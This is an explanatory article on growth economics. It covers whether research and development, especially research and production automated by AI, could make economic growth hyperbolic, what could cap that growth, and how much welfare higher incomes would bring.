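# Super-exponential economic growth from research and development, and its effects on welfare

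## The claim and the growth economics behind it

Economic growth is the rise in the amount and value of what an economy produces. Much of it comes from better technology, and much of that technology comes from research and development (R&D), the organised search for new products and methods. Research raises output, and higher output can pay for more research. In most models of the modern economy, this loop is too weak to speed growth up. Under some assumptions, it is strong enough that the percentage growth rate keeps rising, which economists call super-exponential growth. Research spending would then be worth far more than its ordinary effect on incomes suggests, because it might bring forward a period of very high living standards.

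Tom Davidson raised this possibility in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth* (2022), a report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The report compares the good done by an extra dollar of research with the good done by giving that dollar to someone very poor. Its main estimate assumes that productivity growth gradually fades, but Appendix D sketches some alternatives. In one, a future technology, such as advanced AI, frees research from its need for ever more human researchers. At the extreme, Davidson wrote, research today might hasten an "economic singularity", in which growth is hyperbolic until output nears a very high ceiling. That would bring forward the time when people's lives are "unimaginably happy and fulfilled by today's standard".

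Davidson wrote little more than that about the scenario, at the end of calculations he labelled very rough, and he gave it no weight in his estimate. The estimate already left out cases where research does great harm, so he thought it fair to leave out cases of enormous benefit too. He also wanted a figure that Open Philanthropy could compare with its estimates for other causes. And if such a technology is coming within a century, the funder would rather reduce its risks than speed it up. None of these reasons makes the scenario less plausible, and Davidson found a trend-breaking technology the most plausible of the four ways he considered that growth might escape stagnation.

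The suggestion rests on the answers to four questions:

1. Does research cause hyperbolic growth, or could it do so under conditions that might come about?
2. At what income does the acceleration stop?
3. Does extra research now make the later path of income arrive sooner, and by how many years? (Call that number of years the advance.)
4. How much do people gain from the incomes they then reach?

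A bad answer to any of these questions seriously weakens the claim. For example, Davidson pointed out that if growth is going to take off on a date that today's research cannot affect, the take-off makes today's research *less* valuable, because later discoveries will far outweigh whatever today's researchers add.

### Productivity, capital and ideas

Total factor productivity, written $A$, is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and equipment. A common textbook form is

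$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

with $Y$ for output, $K$ for capital, $L$ for labour and $\alpha$ for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about 35% in Davidson's calculation. If $A$ rises by 1% while workers and machines stay the same, output rises by 1%. Nobody observes $A$ directly. Economists infer it from the part of output that labour and capital leave unexplained, so it also picks up things like better management and a better match of people to jobs. Davidson credits formal R&D with only about 40% of its growth.

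A rise in $A$ also raises output indirectly, by increasing the amount of capital. Davidson's example is a drug such as caffeine that makes everybody slightly better at their jobs. Haircuts, meals and transport improve at once. Toolmakers also work better, so firms get more tools from the same investment, and the extra tools raise output again. Economists call this capital deepening. If capital grows at the same rate as output, a 1% rise in $A$ eventually raises output by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent, or roughly 1.5%.

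Adding capital without improving technology brings diminishing returns. Davidson's blog post *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives the example of building a billion laptops and giving them to the workers who would gain most. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would do very little, because there are only so many people to use them.

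Ideas are not subject to this limit because they are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Every factory that makes a laptop can use the same design at once, even though only one person at a time can use each laptop. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this property in 1990; *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) credits him with formalising the view that progress comes from accumulating non-rival ideas. If the workers and machines double and the new factories copy the old blueprints, output doubles. If the blueprints also improve, output more than doubles, and the research loop depends on that surplus.

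### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the alternatives with an equation that economists often use, in which the yearly increase in a quantity $x$ depends on a power of its present size:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k x^{p}$$

At $p = 1$, growth is exponential. For $p$ between 0 and 1, the amount added each year still rises, but the percentage rate falls. For any $p$ above 1, the percentage rate rises so fast that $x$ follows a hyperbola and reaches infinity at a finite date, which is the singularity in the mathematical sense.

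Double-exponential growth falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, without limit, but income stays finite at every date. Ord obtains it by replacing $x^{p}$ with $x \log x$. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, derive it from an economy where machines can do all human work. Output is then roughly $A$ times $K$, so capital's growth rate is roughly proportional to $A$. If $A$ rises by a steady percentage each year, so does the growth rate.

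Three hypothetical economies each start with an income of 1 and a growth rate of 1% a year, compounded continuously. In the first, the rate stays at 1%. In the second, the rate rises by 2% a year, so it is 1.02% after one year. In the third, the rate rises in proportion to income, so doubling income doubles the growth rate. The third case has $p = 2$, and its income after $t$ years is $1/(1 - t/100)$.

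| Years from now | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.7 | 22.7 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 2.7 | 24.2 | 1,000 |

On the hyperbolic path, income grows slowly for most of the century. It takes 50 years to double, and after 90 years it is still below the double-exponential path. It then grows tenfold in the next nine years and tenfold again in less than eleven months. The formula gives infinite income at year 100. If income is capped at 1,000 times today's level, growth stops about five weeks before year 100. An economy growing at a steady 1% a year would take about 690 years to reach that cap.

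The date of the singularity depends heavily on the power $p$. Starting from 1% growth, it falls $100/(p-1)$ years from now, which is 100 years at $p = 2$ and 1,000 years at $p = 1.1$. So without an estimate of $p$, evidence that growth is hyperbolic would not show that rapid growth is near.

Using such a model doesn't require believing that income will become infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this, and he treats the singularity as physicists often treat theirs, as a sign that something missing from the equation must take over before that date. The hyperbola can still be a useful description of growth before then. In the example, income rises from 10 to 1,000 times today's level within the last ten years before the singularity.

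### Two meanings of "explosive"

Writers on this subject often use the term "explosive growth" in one of two senses. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses it for growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Output would then double every two or three years, instead of every 20 to 30 as it does now. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) has nearly the same threshold, but compares each year's output with the highest level of any earlier year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster does not count. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) instead calls growth explosive when it is super-exponential, whatever its speed.

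An economy can meet one of the two definitions for a long time without meeting the other. The hyperbolic economy in the table is super-exponential from its first day, but it does not grow by 30% within a single year until year 97, when income is already 25 times its starting level. An economy growing at a constant 35% a year passes the 30% test but is only exponential. Explosive growth in world output also need not raise living standards, because output is population times average income and could explode through population growth alone.

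### The research equation

These curves describe growth without explaining it. For an explanation most of the literature starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

$$g_A = \delta \, A^{-\beta} R^{\lambda}$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of productivity $A$, $R$ is research effort (the number of researchers, or spending on them) and $\delta$ is a constant. The growth rate is proportional to $A^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}$.

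Lambda measures how much faster research goes when more people do it at the same time. At $\lambda = 1$, twice the researchers make twice the progress in a year. At 0.4 they make about 1.3 times the progress, and at 0 the newcomers add nothing. Davidson expects a value below 1, since some stages of research have to wait for others and marginal recruits may be less talented. Using a single constant may also overstate the gains from adding researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that the standard models let every doubling of researchers speed progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Extra effort helps only as far as people can split a problem into useful pieces, work on them side by side and combine the results.

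Beta measures how fast ideas get harder to find as technology advances. At $\beta = 1$, once $A$ has doubled, the same research effort produces half the growth rate. (Davidson uses $\phi = 1 - \beta$ instead.) A positive beta also makes the benefit of a one-off burst of research fade. The extra researchers make some of the easier discoveries and leave harder ones for their successors. If later research effort stays as it would have been, the percentage gain in productivity shrinks in proportion to $A^{-\beta}$, so with $\beta = 1$, half of the gain is gone once $A$ has doubled. This is why the benefit fades in Davidson's main estimate, and why an advance, which lasts, would be much more valuable.

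The value of beta separates two families of theory. Both are endogenous in the sense that technology results from choices inside the economy, such as how much to spend on research. In what economists usually call endogenous growth models, $\beta = 0$. A constant number of researchers then keeps productivity growing at a constant rate, and a permanent increase in research can raise that rate permanently. In semi-endogenous models beta is above zero, and a constant research effort produces slower and slower growth: each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta}$ times as long as the one before. Steady growth requires $R^{\lambda}$ to rise as fast as $A^{\beta}$, which gives

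$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \, g_R$$

where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. If $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, research effort has to grow by 2% a year to keep productivity growing by 1%. A negative beta would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier. Constant effort would then be enough for hyperbolic growth, but the modern record points the other way. Davidson notes that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while productivity growth, if anything, slipped.

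That pattern favours a positive beta but does not quite prove it. As Trammell and Korinek explain, some defenders of endogenous models keep beta at zero and suppose that adding people barely speeds up research, so that lambda is also close to zero. Others argue that competition sets the pace, because a firm profits from an invention only until a better one displaces it, and very rapid innovation would leave too little time to earn back the cost. Aggregate data can be used to estimate the ratio of lambda to beta without showing whether both are large or both are tiny. The difference matters a great deal for the value of research, because if lambda is tiny, even a large increase in today's effort would barely change when advances arrive.

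If beta is positive, acceleration has to come through $R$. Davidson's 2021 report describes how this may have worked for most of history: new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Restarting it would require higher output to increase research effort without a larger population, for instance through machines that can do research themselves. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers such an acceleration distinctly possible, although US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. He expects it to come slowly, because the tasks that still need people will hold back the rest.

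### What a higher income is worth

Davidson was careful to add in 2021 that explosive growth would not necessarily be a good outcome. To put a value on income, economists use a utility function, which converts income into units of wellbeing. A standard one is

$$u(c) = \frac{c^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} \quad (\gamma \neq 1), \qquad u(c) = \ln c \quad (\gamma = 1)$$

where $c$ is income as a multiple of today's. Gamma sets how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. For someone with twice the income, an extra dollar is worth half as much at $\gamma = 1$ and a quarter as much at $\gamma = 2$.

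With $\gamma = 1$, known as log utility, each doubling of income adds about 0.69 units of utility, whatever the person's starting income. Davidson's main calculation uses this form. Reaching the example's ceiling of 1,000 times today's income takes almost exactly ten doublings, so it brings about ten times the benefit of the first doubling.

With $\gamma = 2$ the function becomes $1 - 1/c$. The first doubling of income adds 0.5 and the next adds 0.25. A thousandfold rise adds 0.999 in total, and no rise can add more than 1. All growth after the first doubling therefore adds no more than the first doubling did, and a ceiling at 1,000 times today's income is barely better than one at 100 times. This function gives little support to the idea that growth would make lives unimaginably happy. Davidson acknowledged that utility might level off faster than the logarithm, but he also thought the logarithm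 might understate the gains, because people may value the new things that research makes possible, such as the internet, at more than the rise in measured income.

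## When growth models with research spending turn hyperbolic

The research equation shows how quickly progress slows when beta is positive and the number of researchers is fixed. Set productivity to 1 today, and the growth rate becomes $g_A = g_0 A^{-\beta}$, where $g_0$ is today's rate. The solution is

$$A(t) = (1 + \beta g_0 t)^{1/\beta}$$

Productivity keeps rising forever, but its growth rate falls towards zero. *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) reports a 2020 estimate for the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which is equivalent to $\beta = 3.1$ if $\lambda = 1$. With that value and 1% growth today, productivity after a century is only 1.6 times its present level and is growing by about a quarter of a percent a year. The first doubling takes about 240 years, and the second takes about another 2,100.

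In the models that turn hyperbolic, machines supply the extra research effort, and an economy can buy them with its own output.

### Machines in the laboratory only

Trammell and Korinek begin with an economy in which machines do the research but production still depends on people. Output is then roughly productivity times the number of workers, and the stock of machines grows in line with output. With a constant population, research effort is proportional to $A$, so

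$$g_A \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

A 1% rise in productivity now lowers the growth rate by $\beta$ percent, because further ideas become harder to find, and raises it by $\lambda$ percent, because it pays for more machines. Growth is hyperbolic if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. Based on the figures from Bloom and colleagues, $\lambda$ is only about a third of $\beta$, so the growth rate still falls, but more slowly than before.

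If the population is growing, automated research raises long-run productivity growth but doesn't make it explosive. Productivity growth rises from $\lambda/\beta$ times the population growth rate to $\lambda/(\beta-\lambda)$ times, or from a third of it to a half.

Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, study the same two effects in an economy that spends a fixed share of its savings on research and whose knowledge gradually becomes obsolete. If finding new ideas gets harder extremely fast as knowledge grows, the economy can swing between high and low levels of knowledge. When knowledge is plentiful, discoveries come too slowly to replace what becomes obsolete, so knowledge shrinks. Discovery then becomes easier, and the stock of knowledge overshoots again. The researchers describe the parameter values behind their most complex cycles as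 a theoretical stress test, so those cycles are mathematically possible but not a forecast.

### The one-sector condition

The loop gets stronger if machines also take over production. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out how much automation a singularity needs, and Trammell and Korinek restated the result in a simpler form. With a constant population,

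$$Y \propto A K^{\alpha}, \qquad g_A \propto A^{-\beta} K^{\xi}$$

Aghion and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as the fraction of production tasks that machines do and $\xi$ as the fraction of research tasks. In this kind of model, $\alpha$ is still capital's share of income, about a third today.

Suppose that capital stays in proportion to output. Then $K \propto A K^{\alpha}$, and solving for $K$ gives $K \propto A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. Putting this into the research equation gives

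$$g_A \propto A^{\,\xi/(1-\alpha)\, -\, \beta}$$

The growth rate rises with productivity, and growth is hyperbolic, if

$$\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha} > \beta$$

The left side measures the strength of the loop. A 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output and capital by $1/(1-\alpha)$ percent, through the capital deepening described earlier. The extra capital speeds up research by $\xi/(1-\alpha)$ percent. Growth accelerates only if this gain exceeds the $\beta$ percent lost because ideas have become harder to find.

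If machines do all research ($\xi = 1$) and $\beta = 3.1$, then at today's $\alpha$ of one third, the left side is 1.5 and growth does not explode. It explodes only once $\alpha$ passes $1 - 1/3.1$, or about 0.68, which means machines would also have to do about two thirds of the work in the rest of the economy. The table gives the value that $\xi$ must exceed at different levels of automation in production.

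| Production tasks done by machines ($\alpha$) | Research tasks machines must do ($\xi$) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | more than all of them (2.07) |
| 0.5 | more than all of them (1.55) |
| 0.68 | all of them (1.0) |
| 0.8 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |

Automating production therefore matters as well as automating research. Fully automating research is not enough to make growth hyperbolic if people still do most other work, whereas fully automating production ($\alpha = 1$) is enough for any positive $\xi$, however high $\beta$ is.

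*Explosive growth from AI automation* reaches the same threshold by writing the condition as $\lambda/\beta + \alpha > 1$ and using 0.32 for the ratio. It takes $\alpha$ to be about 1 once AI systems can do people's jobs, because copying every factory and the AI workers in it should double output. The condition would still hold if copying fell well short of doubling output, as long as $\alpha$ stayed above 0.68.

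Everything so far assumes that tasks can substitute for one another fairly well. If they can't, the few tasks left to people may hold back the rest. Aghion and colleagues find that a singularity then seems to require automating every task.

### How firm is the threshold of 0.68?

The threshold depends on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$, not on either alone. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1.55$, it would still be 0.68. But the ratio is uncertain and could differ for machines.

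Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen as the profession has grown. If so, some of the apparent decline in research productivity comes from weaker recruits. Research done by AI needn't have this problem, since a laboratory can run many copies of its best model. After adjusting for the change in ability, Ekerdt and Wu put the ratio at about 3/5, which lowers the threshold for $\alpha$ from 0.68 to 0.4, not far above its current value of a third.

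Machines might also lower beta. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two reasons why ideas get harder to find. The first is the burden of knowledge, which means that people have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier. An AI system might be able to absorb far more of what is already known. The second is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which leaves the harder ones for machines too. How far AI could lower beta depends on how much of the past slowdown came from each cause, and the aggregate estimates don't separate them.

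Some fields look much more favourable to hyperbolic growth than the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek put the ratio at about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, before allowing for help from progress elsewhere. A ratio above 1 meets the condition even if people do all other work. But an economy needs more than chips and software, so the one-sector condition isn't enough to determine what happens when such fields accelerate first. Davidson and colleagues derive a version of the condition for many linked sectors.

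### A gap in the proof

The derivation above assumes that capital stays in proportion to output, which isn't quite true. If people save a constant share of their income, capital can grow faster only when output is higher relative to capital. So capital falls behind output as growth speeds up, and it isn't obvious that the loop still works.

Aghion and colleagues tried to prove that it does, but the last step of their proof was wrong. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, credits Trammell with spotting the error and supplying a correct proof, so the condition still holds. Jones had always suspected a neater proof existed, and the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one in December 2025.

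One way to see why is to follow the growth rates themselves. Let $u$ be the growth rate of productivity and $v$ the growth rate of capital, and ignore the wearing out of machines. The two equations of the model give

$$\frac{\dot u}{u} = \xi v - \beta u, \qquad \frac{\dot v}{v} = u - (1-\alpha)v$$

where a dot means the change per year. If $u/v$ is high, these equations push it down, and if it is low, they push it up. It settles at $(\xi + 1 - \alpha)/(1+\beta)$. Substituting that value into the second equation gives

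$$\dot v = \frac{\xi - \beta(1-\alpha)}{1+\beta}\, v^{2}$$

The growth rate of capital therefore follows its own hyperbola if $\xi$ exceeds $\beta(1-\alpha)$, the same condition as before. The lag makes the acceleration more gradual but does not change the threshold.

### The example path and its speed

The hyperbolic economy in the earlier table is the example used from here on. Its income $x$, as a multiple of today's, follows

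$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.01\, x^{2}$$

Dividing both sides by $x^2$ shows that $1/x$ falls by 0.01 every year, which gives the formula behind the table, $x = 1/(1 - t/100)$. On this path, income grows tenfold in 90 years and a hundredfold in 99, while steady growth of 1% would take about 230 and 460 years. Each tenfold rise takes nine tenths of the time left before the singularity. The growth rate is one divided by the number of years left, so it is 1% with a century to go, 10% with a decade and 100% with a year.

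How much automation would such a path take? If capital kept pace with output, the one-sector model would give income growth with a power of

$$p = 1 + \xi - \beta(1-\alpha)$$

Complete automation of research and production gives $p = 2$, as in the example. Just past the threshold, growth accelerates much more slowly. At $\alpha = 0.70$ and $\xi = 1$, $p$ is only 1.07, and an economy that starts at 1% growth would take about 1,400 years to reach its singularity.

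The lag in capital flattens the path further. With $\beta = 3.1$, the lag lowers $p$ to about 1.2 under complete automation and to 1.02 at $\alpha = 0.70$. So the example path accelerates more sharply than this model does with economy-wide estimates of research productivity. The example path is useful for arithmetic, but its dates are not predictions.

The separate sizes of lambda and beta affect $p$, although they don't affect the threshold. If machines still do all the research, halving both parameters also halves $p - 1$ in the formula above.

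### Research that more effort cannot speed up

All of these results assume that more research effort always brings faster progress. Some economists think that the rate of progress has a maximum. Trammell and Korinek describe a version in which productivity growth depends on research effort but can never exceed a fixed rate, perhaps because experiments have to be done in sequence. This is the case mentioned earlier in which beta is zero and extra researchers add almost nothing.

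Automated research would then raise the growth rate to its maximum and leave it there. The idea of a maximum has some intuitive appeal. In the post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell suggests that perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

A limit on how fast productivity can grow rules out a singularity, but not very fast growth. If machines could also do all production, output would grow double-exponentially, as in the earlier case where it is roughly $A$ times $K$. If productivity grew at a limit of 4% a year, the part of growth that comes from machines building machines would double about every 17 years. Starting at 5%, it would pass 30% in under half a century.

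The limit might also change. People are slow to exchange what they know, while a large AI system can work as a single well-connected whole, so automated research may be easier to divide up than human research. Faster chips could raise the limit as technology advances. Growth might then be explosive after all, though Trammell and Korinek say one can only speculate about how the limit would change.

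### Innovators who fear their rivals

The view that competition sets the pace of innovation comes from Schumpeterian models, named after Joseph Schumpeter, who described innovation as creative destruction. Faster growth is technically possible in these models, but nobody finds it worth paying for.

The value of an invention is roughly its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly rate at which new inventions replace old ones. With interest at 5%, an invention that earns $1 million a year is worth about $6.7 million if firms expect it to last ten years on average, but only about $83,000 if they expect it to last a month. That may be less than it cost to develop, so investment in research falls before innovation gets that fast.

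As Trammell and Korinek point out, many Schumpeterian models already treat capital as the only input to research, yet these models don't produce explosive growth. Research in them is limited by a lack of profit rather than a lack of researchers, so automating it may do nothing for growth.

An appendix by Aghion and colleagues goes further, with a model in which AI stops growth. In the model, a new general technology arrives, and then people invent a product that uses it. AI makes new technologies arrive faster. As the wait for the next one shrinks to zero, inventors expect their products to be obsolete immediately, so they stop inventing.

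This result is fragile, as the appendix explains. If AI can also do the second step, growth can be explosive again. And if speeding up the first step costs money, nobody will pay for it once the inventors have given up, so AI never gets far enough to stop growth.

Even in its milder form, the Schumpeterian limit applies to research that must recoup its cost through profit. A government or philanthropic funder doesn't need a monopoly to justify its spending, so the limit is a weaker objection to Davidson's suggestion about philanthropic research than to a forecast of what markets will do by themselves.

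### More researchers, more products

A related group, called second-wave endogenous models, explains steady growth by the number of different products. The first appeared in Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects*. Each product improves at a constant percentage rate if the number of researchers working on it is fixed. A larger population invents more products, so the extra researchers spread across them and the rate stays the same.

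The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses a similar idea to argue against explosive growth, saying that increasing returns in one firm need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. In its example, the more pizza a pizzeria sells, the more it can spend on making pizza efficiently. But customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and not all ideas about making pizza help with making hamburgers.

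Trammell's post replies that most second-wave models have a very strange implication. If research per product determines the growth rate, cutting the number of products would speed up growth. In most of these models, a large enough quantity of old products can also make up for missing variety. An economy could therefore keep narrowing its range of products, concentrate more and more researchers on each, and reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. Any country or large firm could have tried this.

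There are two ways out, according to Trammell, and they point in opposite directions:

- Extra researchers on one product may add very little, as in Young's original model. Growth is then double-exponential at best, even with everything automated.
- The economy may have wasted most of its research on needless variety all along. Hyperbolic growth would then have been available for generations, and automated researchers could set it off just by coordinating better, without being smarter or more numerous than people were.

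Trammell finds the second much less plausible. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates the waste it implies. Under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety to early modern levels would be as valuable as a roughly hundredfold rise in output. In the abstract, Trammell also calls the escape through severely diminishing returns empirically questionable, and concludes that growing product variety is not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

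The evidence is inconclusive. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on individual products had to grow just to keep progress steady, which seems to favour the view that ideas get harder to find. But second-wave models can also allow for this if entrepreneurs move to a new product once the old one becomes too hard to improve. Trammell's best guess is that ideas getting harder to find explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity.

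### Learning that needs real production

Some knowledge comes only from making and using things. Manufacturers find out what goes wrong with a new process by running it, and much of the recent progress in AI came from learning to use the large amount of text and images that people had already put on the internet. If research requires such knowledge, even a million highly capable AI systems would eventually have to wait for the economy to produce more of it. Trammell and Korinek raise this as a possible limit on automated research.

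A need for real-world experience would mainly slow scenarios in which better software creates more effective AI researchers, who write still better software, with little change in the physical economy. The one-sector condition is less affected, because research effort in that model already grows only as fast as output. If experience also grows as fast as output, the same loop can still accelerate, at the pace of the whole economy.

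### The knife-edge objection

An older criticism is that models like these behave sensibly only at one exact parameter value. Robert Solow, who developed the standard model of growth through capital accumulation, gave the classic version in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (Solow 1994). He criticised a group of models in which growth continues for ever because returns to capital are exactly constant, so 10% more capital always gives 10% more output. Growth dies out if returns are slightly lower, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if they are slightly higher.

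Solow's example sets output equal to $K^{1.05}$, so 20% more capital raises output by a little over 21%. Economists might not be able to distinguish this from constant returns. If the economy saves a tenth of its output and starts with capital worth about a year's output, output becomes infinite in about 200 years. If it starts with capital worth three years' output, this takes about 600 years. Solow thought it very implausible that returns would be exactly constant.

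The Foundation for American Innovation used Solow's argument to object to explosive growth, which it called a trivial consequence of knife-edge assumptions. This is partly a misreading. In the one-sector model with complete automation of research, growth is hyperbolic for every $\alpha$ from 0.68 to 1, a wide range. Constant exponential growth without a growing population is the knife-edge case, because it requires the two sides of the condition to be exactly equal. Solow's argument is therefore more damaging to steady growth than to hyperbolic growth.

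The objection still has some force, because a small error in an estimated parameter can change a model's long-run prediction from stagnation to infinity. But income over the next century would be much the same at $\alpha = 0.70$, where the singularity is more than a thousand years away, as at $\alpha = 0.66$, where there is no singularity.

With a growing population, growth also speeds up well before the threshold. Le Van and colleagues derive a general formula for long-run growth in this case. With research fully automated, $\beta = 3.1$ and population growth of 1% a year, it implies productivity growth of about 0.9% a year at $\alpha = 0.5$, 1.7% at 0.6 and 6% at 0.66. An economy must therefore pass the threshold by a wide margin for crossing it to matter much over the next century or two.

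Almeida and colleagues used US data to simulate three ways in which AI might help human researchers, and found explosive growth only under very specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters. They did not model AI that matches people in every area, which they called science fiction in January 2024. In that case $\alpha$ and $\xi$ approach 1, so their models are a poor guide to complete automation.

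The Foundation for American Innovation also raises an objection that is harder to answer. It expects the returns to research to keep shrinking unless there is a major technological breakthrough, so that the ratio of 0.32 would drift towards zero. The one-sector condition allows for ideas getting harder to find, but only at a constant rate. Economists estimated that rate from an economy with human researchers and growth of a few percent a year, and hyperbolic growth would soon move the economy far outside those conditions. Trammell and Korinek accept that if there is only a finite number of technologies to discover, beta must eventually rise without limit, and productivity growth then ends.

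## What would stop the acceleration, and at what income

No economy could follow the example path all the way to year 100. On that path, income always doubles in half the time left before the singularity. With two years to go, it doubles in a year. With an hour to go, it would have to double in thirty minutes, which would mean building the equivalent of every existing mine, factory and power station in that time. With a hundredth of a second to go, output would have to double in less time than light takes to cross the Earth.

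Something must therefore slow growth before year 100, and the welfare case depends on how rich people are when that happens. Bringing growth forward adds little welfare if income stalls at twice today's level, but a great deal if it stalls at 1,000 times today's level, at least under log utility.

### The example path with a ceiling

The simplest way to add a ceiling is to multiply growth by a factor that shrinks to zero as income approaches it:

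$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.01\,x^{2}\left(1 - \frac{x}{1000}\right)$$

At ten times today's income, the new factor slows growth by only 1%. At 500 times it halves growth, and at 1,000 times growth stops. For a general ceiling $M$, the time needed to reach income $x$ is

$$t = 100\left[1 - \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{M}\ln\frac{x(M-1)}{M-x}\right]$$

The first two terms in the brackets give the original hyperbola, and the last is the delay from the ceiling. With $M = 1000$, income reaches 990 times its present level at about year 101, only 14 months later than without a ceiling.

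| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's income | Fastest growth rate | Year income reaches half the ceiling | Year income reaches 99% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 102 | 158 |
| 100 | 25% | 103 | 108 |
| 1,000 | 250% | 100.5 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 2,500% | 100.1 | 100.1 |

The height of the income ceiling has little effect on when the economy gets halfway to it, but a large effect on how much growth accelerates. With a ceiling of 100, growth stays below 30% a year, but people still end up a hundred times richer.

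Other limits restrict the speed of growth rather than the level of income. Damon Binder argues in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how fast physical capital can reproduce itself. He estimates this speed from government tables of what each industry buys from the others. Forethought's interview with Binder, *How fast is post-AGI growth*, gives the main result as roughly one doubling a year, even under conservative assumptions.

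On the example path, such a speed limit would start to constrain growth about a year and a half before the singularity, when income is 69 times today's. Income would then grow exponentially and reach 1,000 times today's level in year 102. Even if growth could never exceed 10% a year, income would reach that level by about year 138. A speed limit therefore delays the welfare gains but doesn't reduce how large they can eventually become.

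### Energy, heat and land

Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate a little more cautiously that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. There is less room for growth in land use, because built-up areas already cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land and so could expand less than a hundredfold.

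Heat may become a problem before energy runs out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2018) calculates that $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ watts of energy use would warm the Earth by 12°C, and $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ watts by 7°C. Faster growth would bring these limits sooner but not change them. Energy use would reach the 12°C limit by 2370 if it grew by 2% a year, and by about 2120 if it grew by 7%. In both cases, it would have risen about a thousandfold.

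Few people would accept 12°C of warming. Warming from waste heat is nearly proportional to energy use, so limiting it to 1°C would allow roughly 80 times today's energy use. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) combines waste heat with greenhouse warming and sets the limit at 7°C above pre-industrial temperatures. It finds that output growing at 2% a year would reach that limit within a few centuries at best, unless growth came to need much less energy or the economy expanded into space.

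*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers a more extreme limit, at which waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water. That would take roughly 20,000 times today's energy use, ignoring the greenhouse effect. The problem applies mainly to fuels and nuclear fusion, which add new heat to the planet. Sunlight falling on a solar panel would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway.

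Computation is a much looser limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that fundamental physics would allow computers on Earth to run about $10^{17}$ virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population. An even more remote limit is the mass of the Earth, which would make about $5 \times 10^{14}$ times as many human brains as there are today, according to a reader's comment on the essay *This Can't Go On*.

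It is therefore physically possible for a population of the present size to reach a ceiling of 1,000 times today's income, but probably not with today's methods. If people tolerated only 1°C of extra warming from waste heat, each unit of energy would have to produce about 12 times as much output as it does now. Heavy use of solar power, or moving industry into space, would reduce that requirement.

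### Running out of ideas

Useful ideas might run out before energy does. In *Comments from reviewer*, an exchange with a report's author about explosive growth, the reviewer compares research to fishing a large but finite number of ideas out of a pond. AI might catch the rest very quickly, but it couldn't add any. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly argues that a society can discover Maxwell's equations or raise literacy to 100% only once.

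How far incomes can rise on a limited stock of ideas depends on how much of production machines do. In the one-sector model, output eventually rises in proportion to $A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of production tasks that machines do. To raise output a thousandfold:

- at $\alpha = 1/3$, about today's value, productivity must rise 100-fold;
- at $\alpha = 2/3$, it must rise tenfold;
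- at $\alpha = 0.95$, it must rise by only 41%.

At $\alpha = 1$, machines can go on building machines without any new ideas, until something else runs short.

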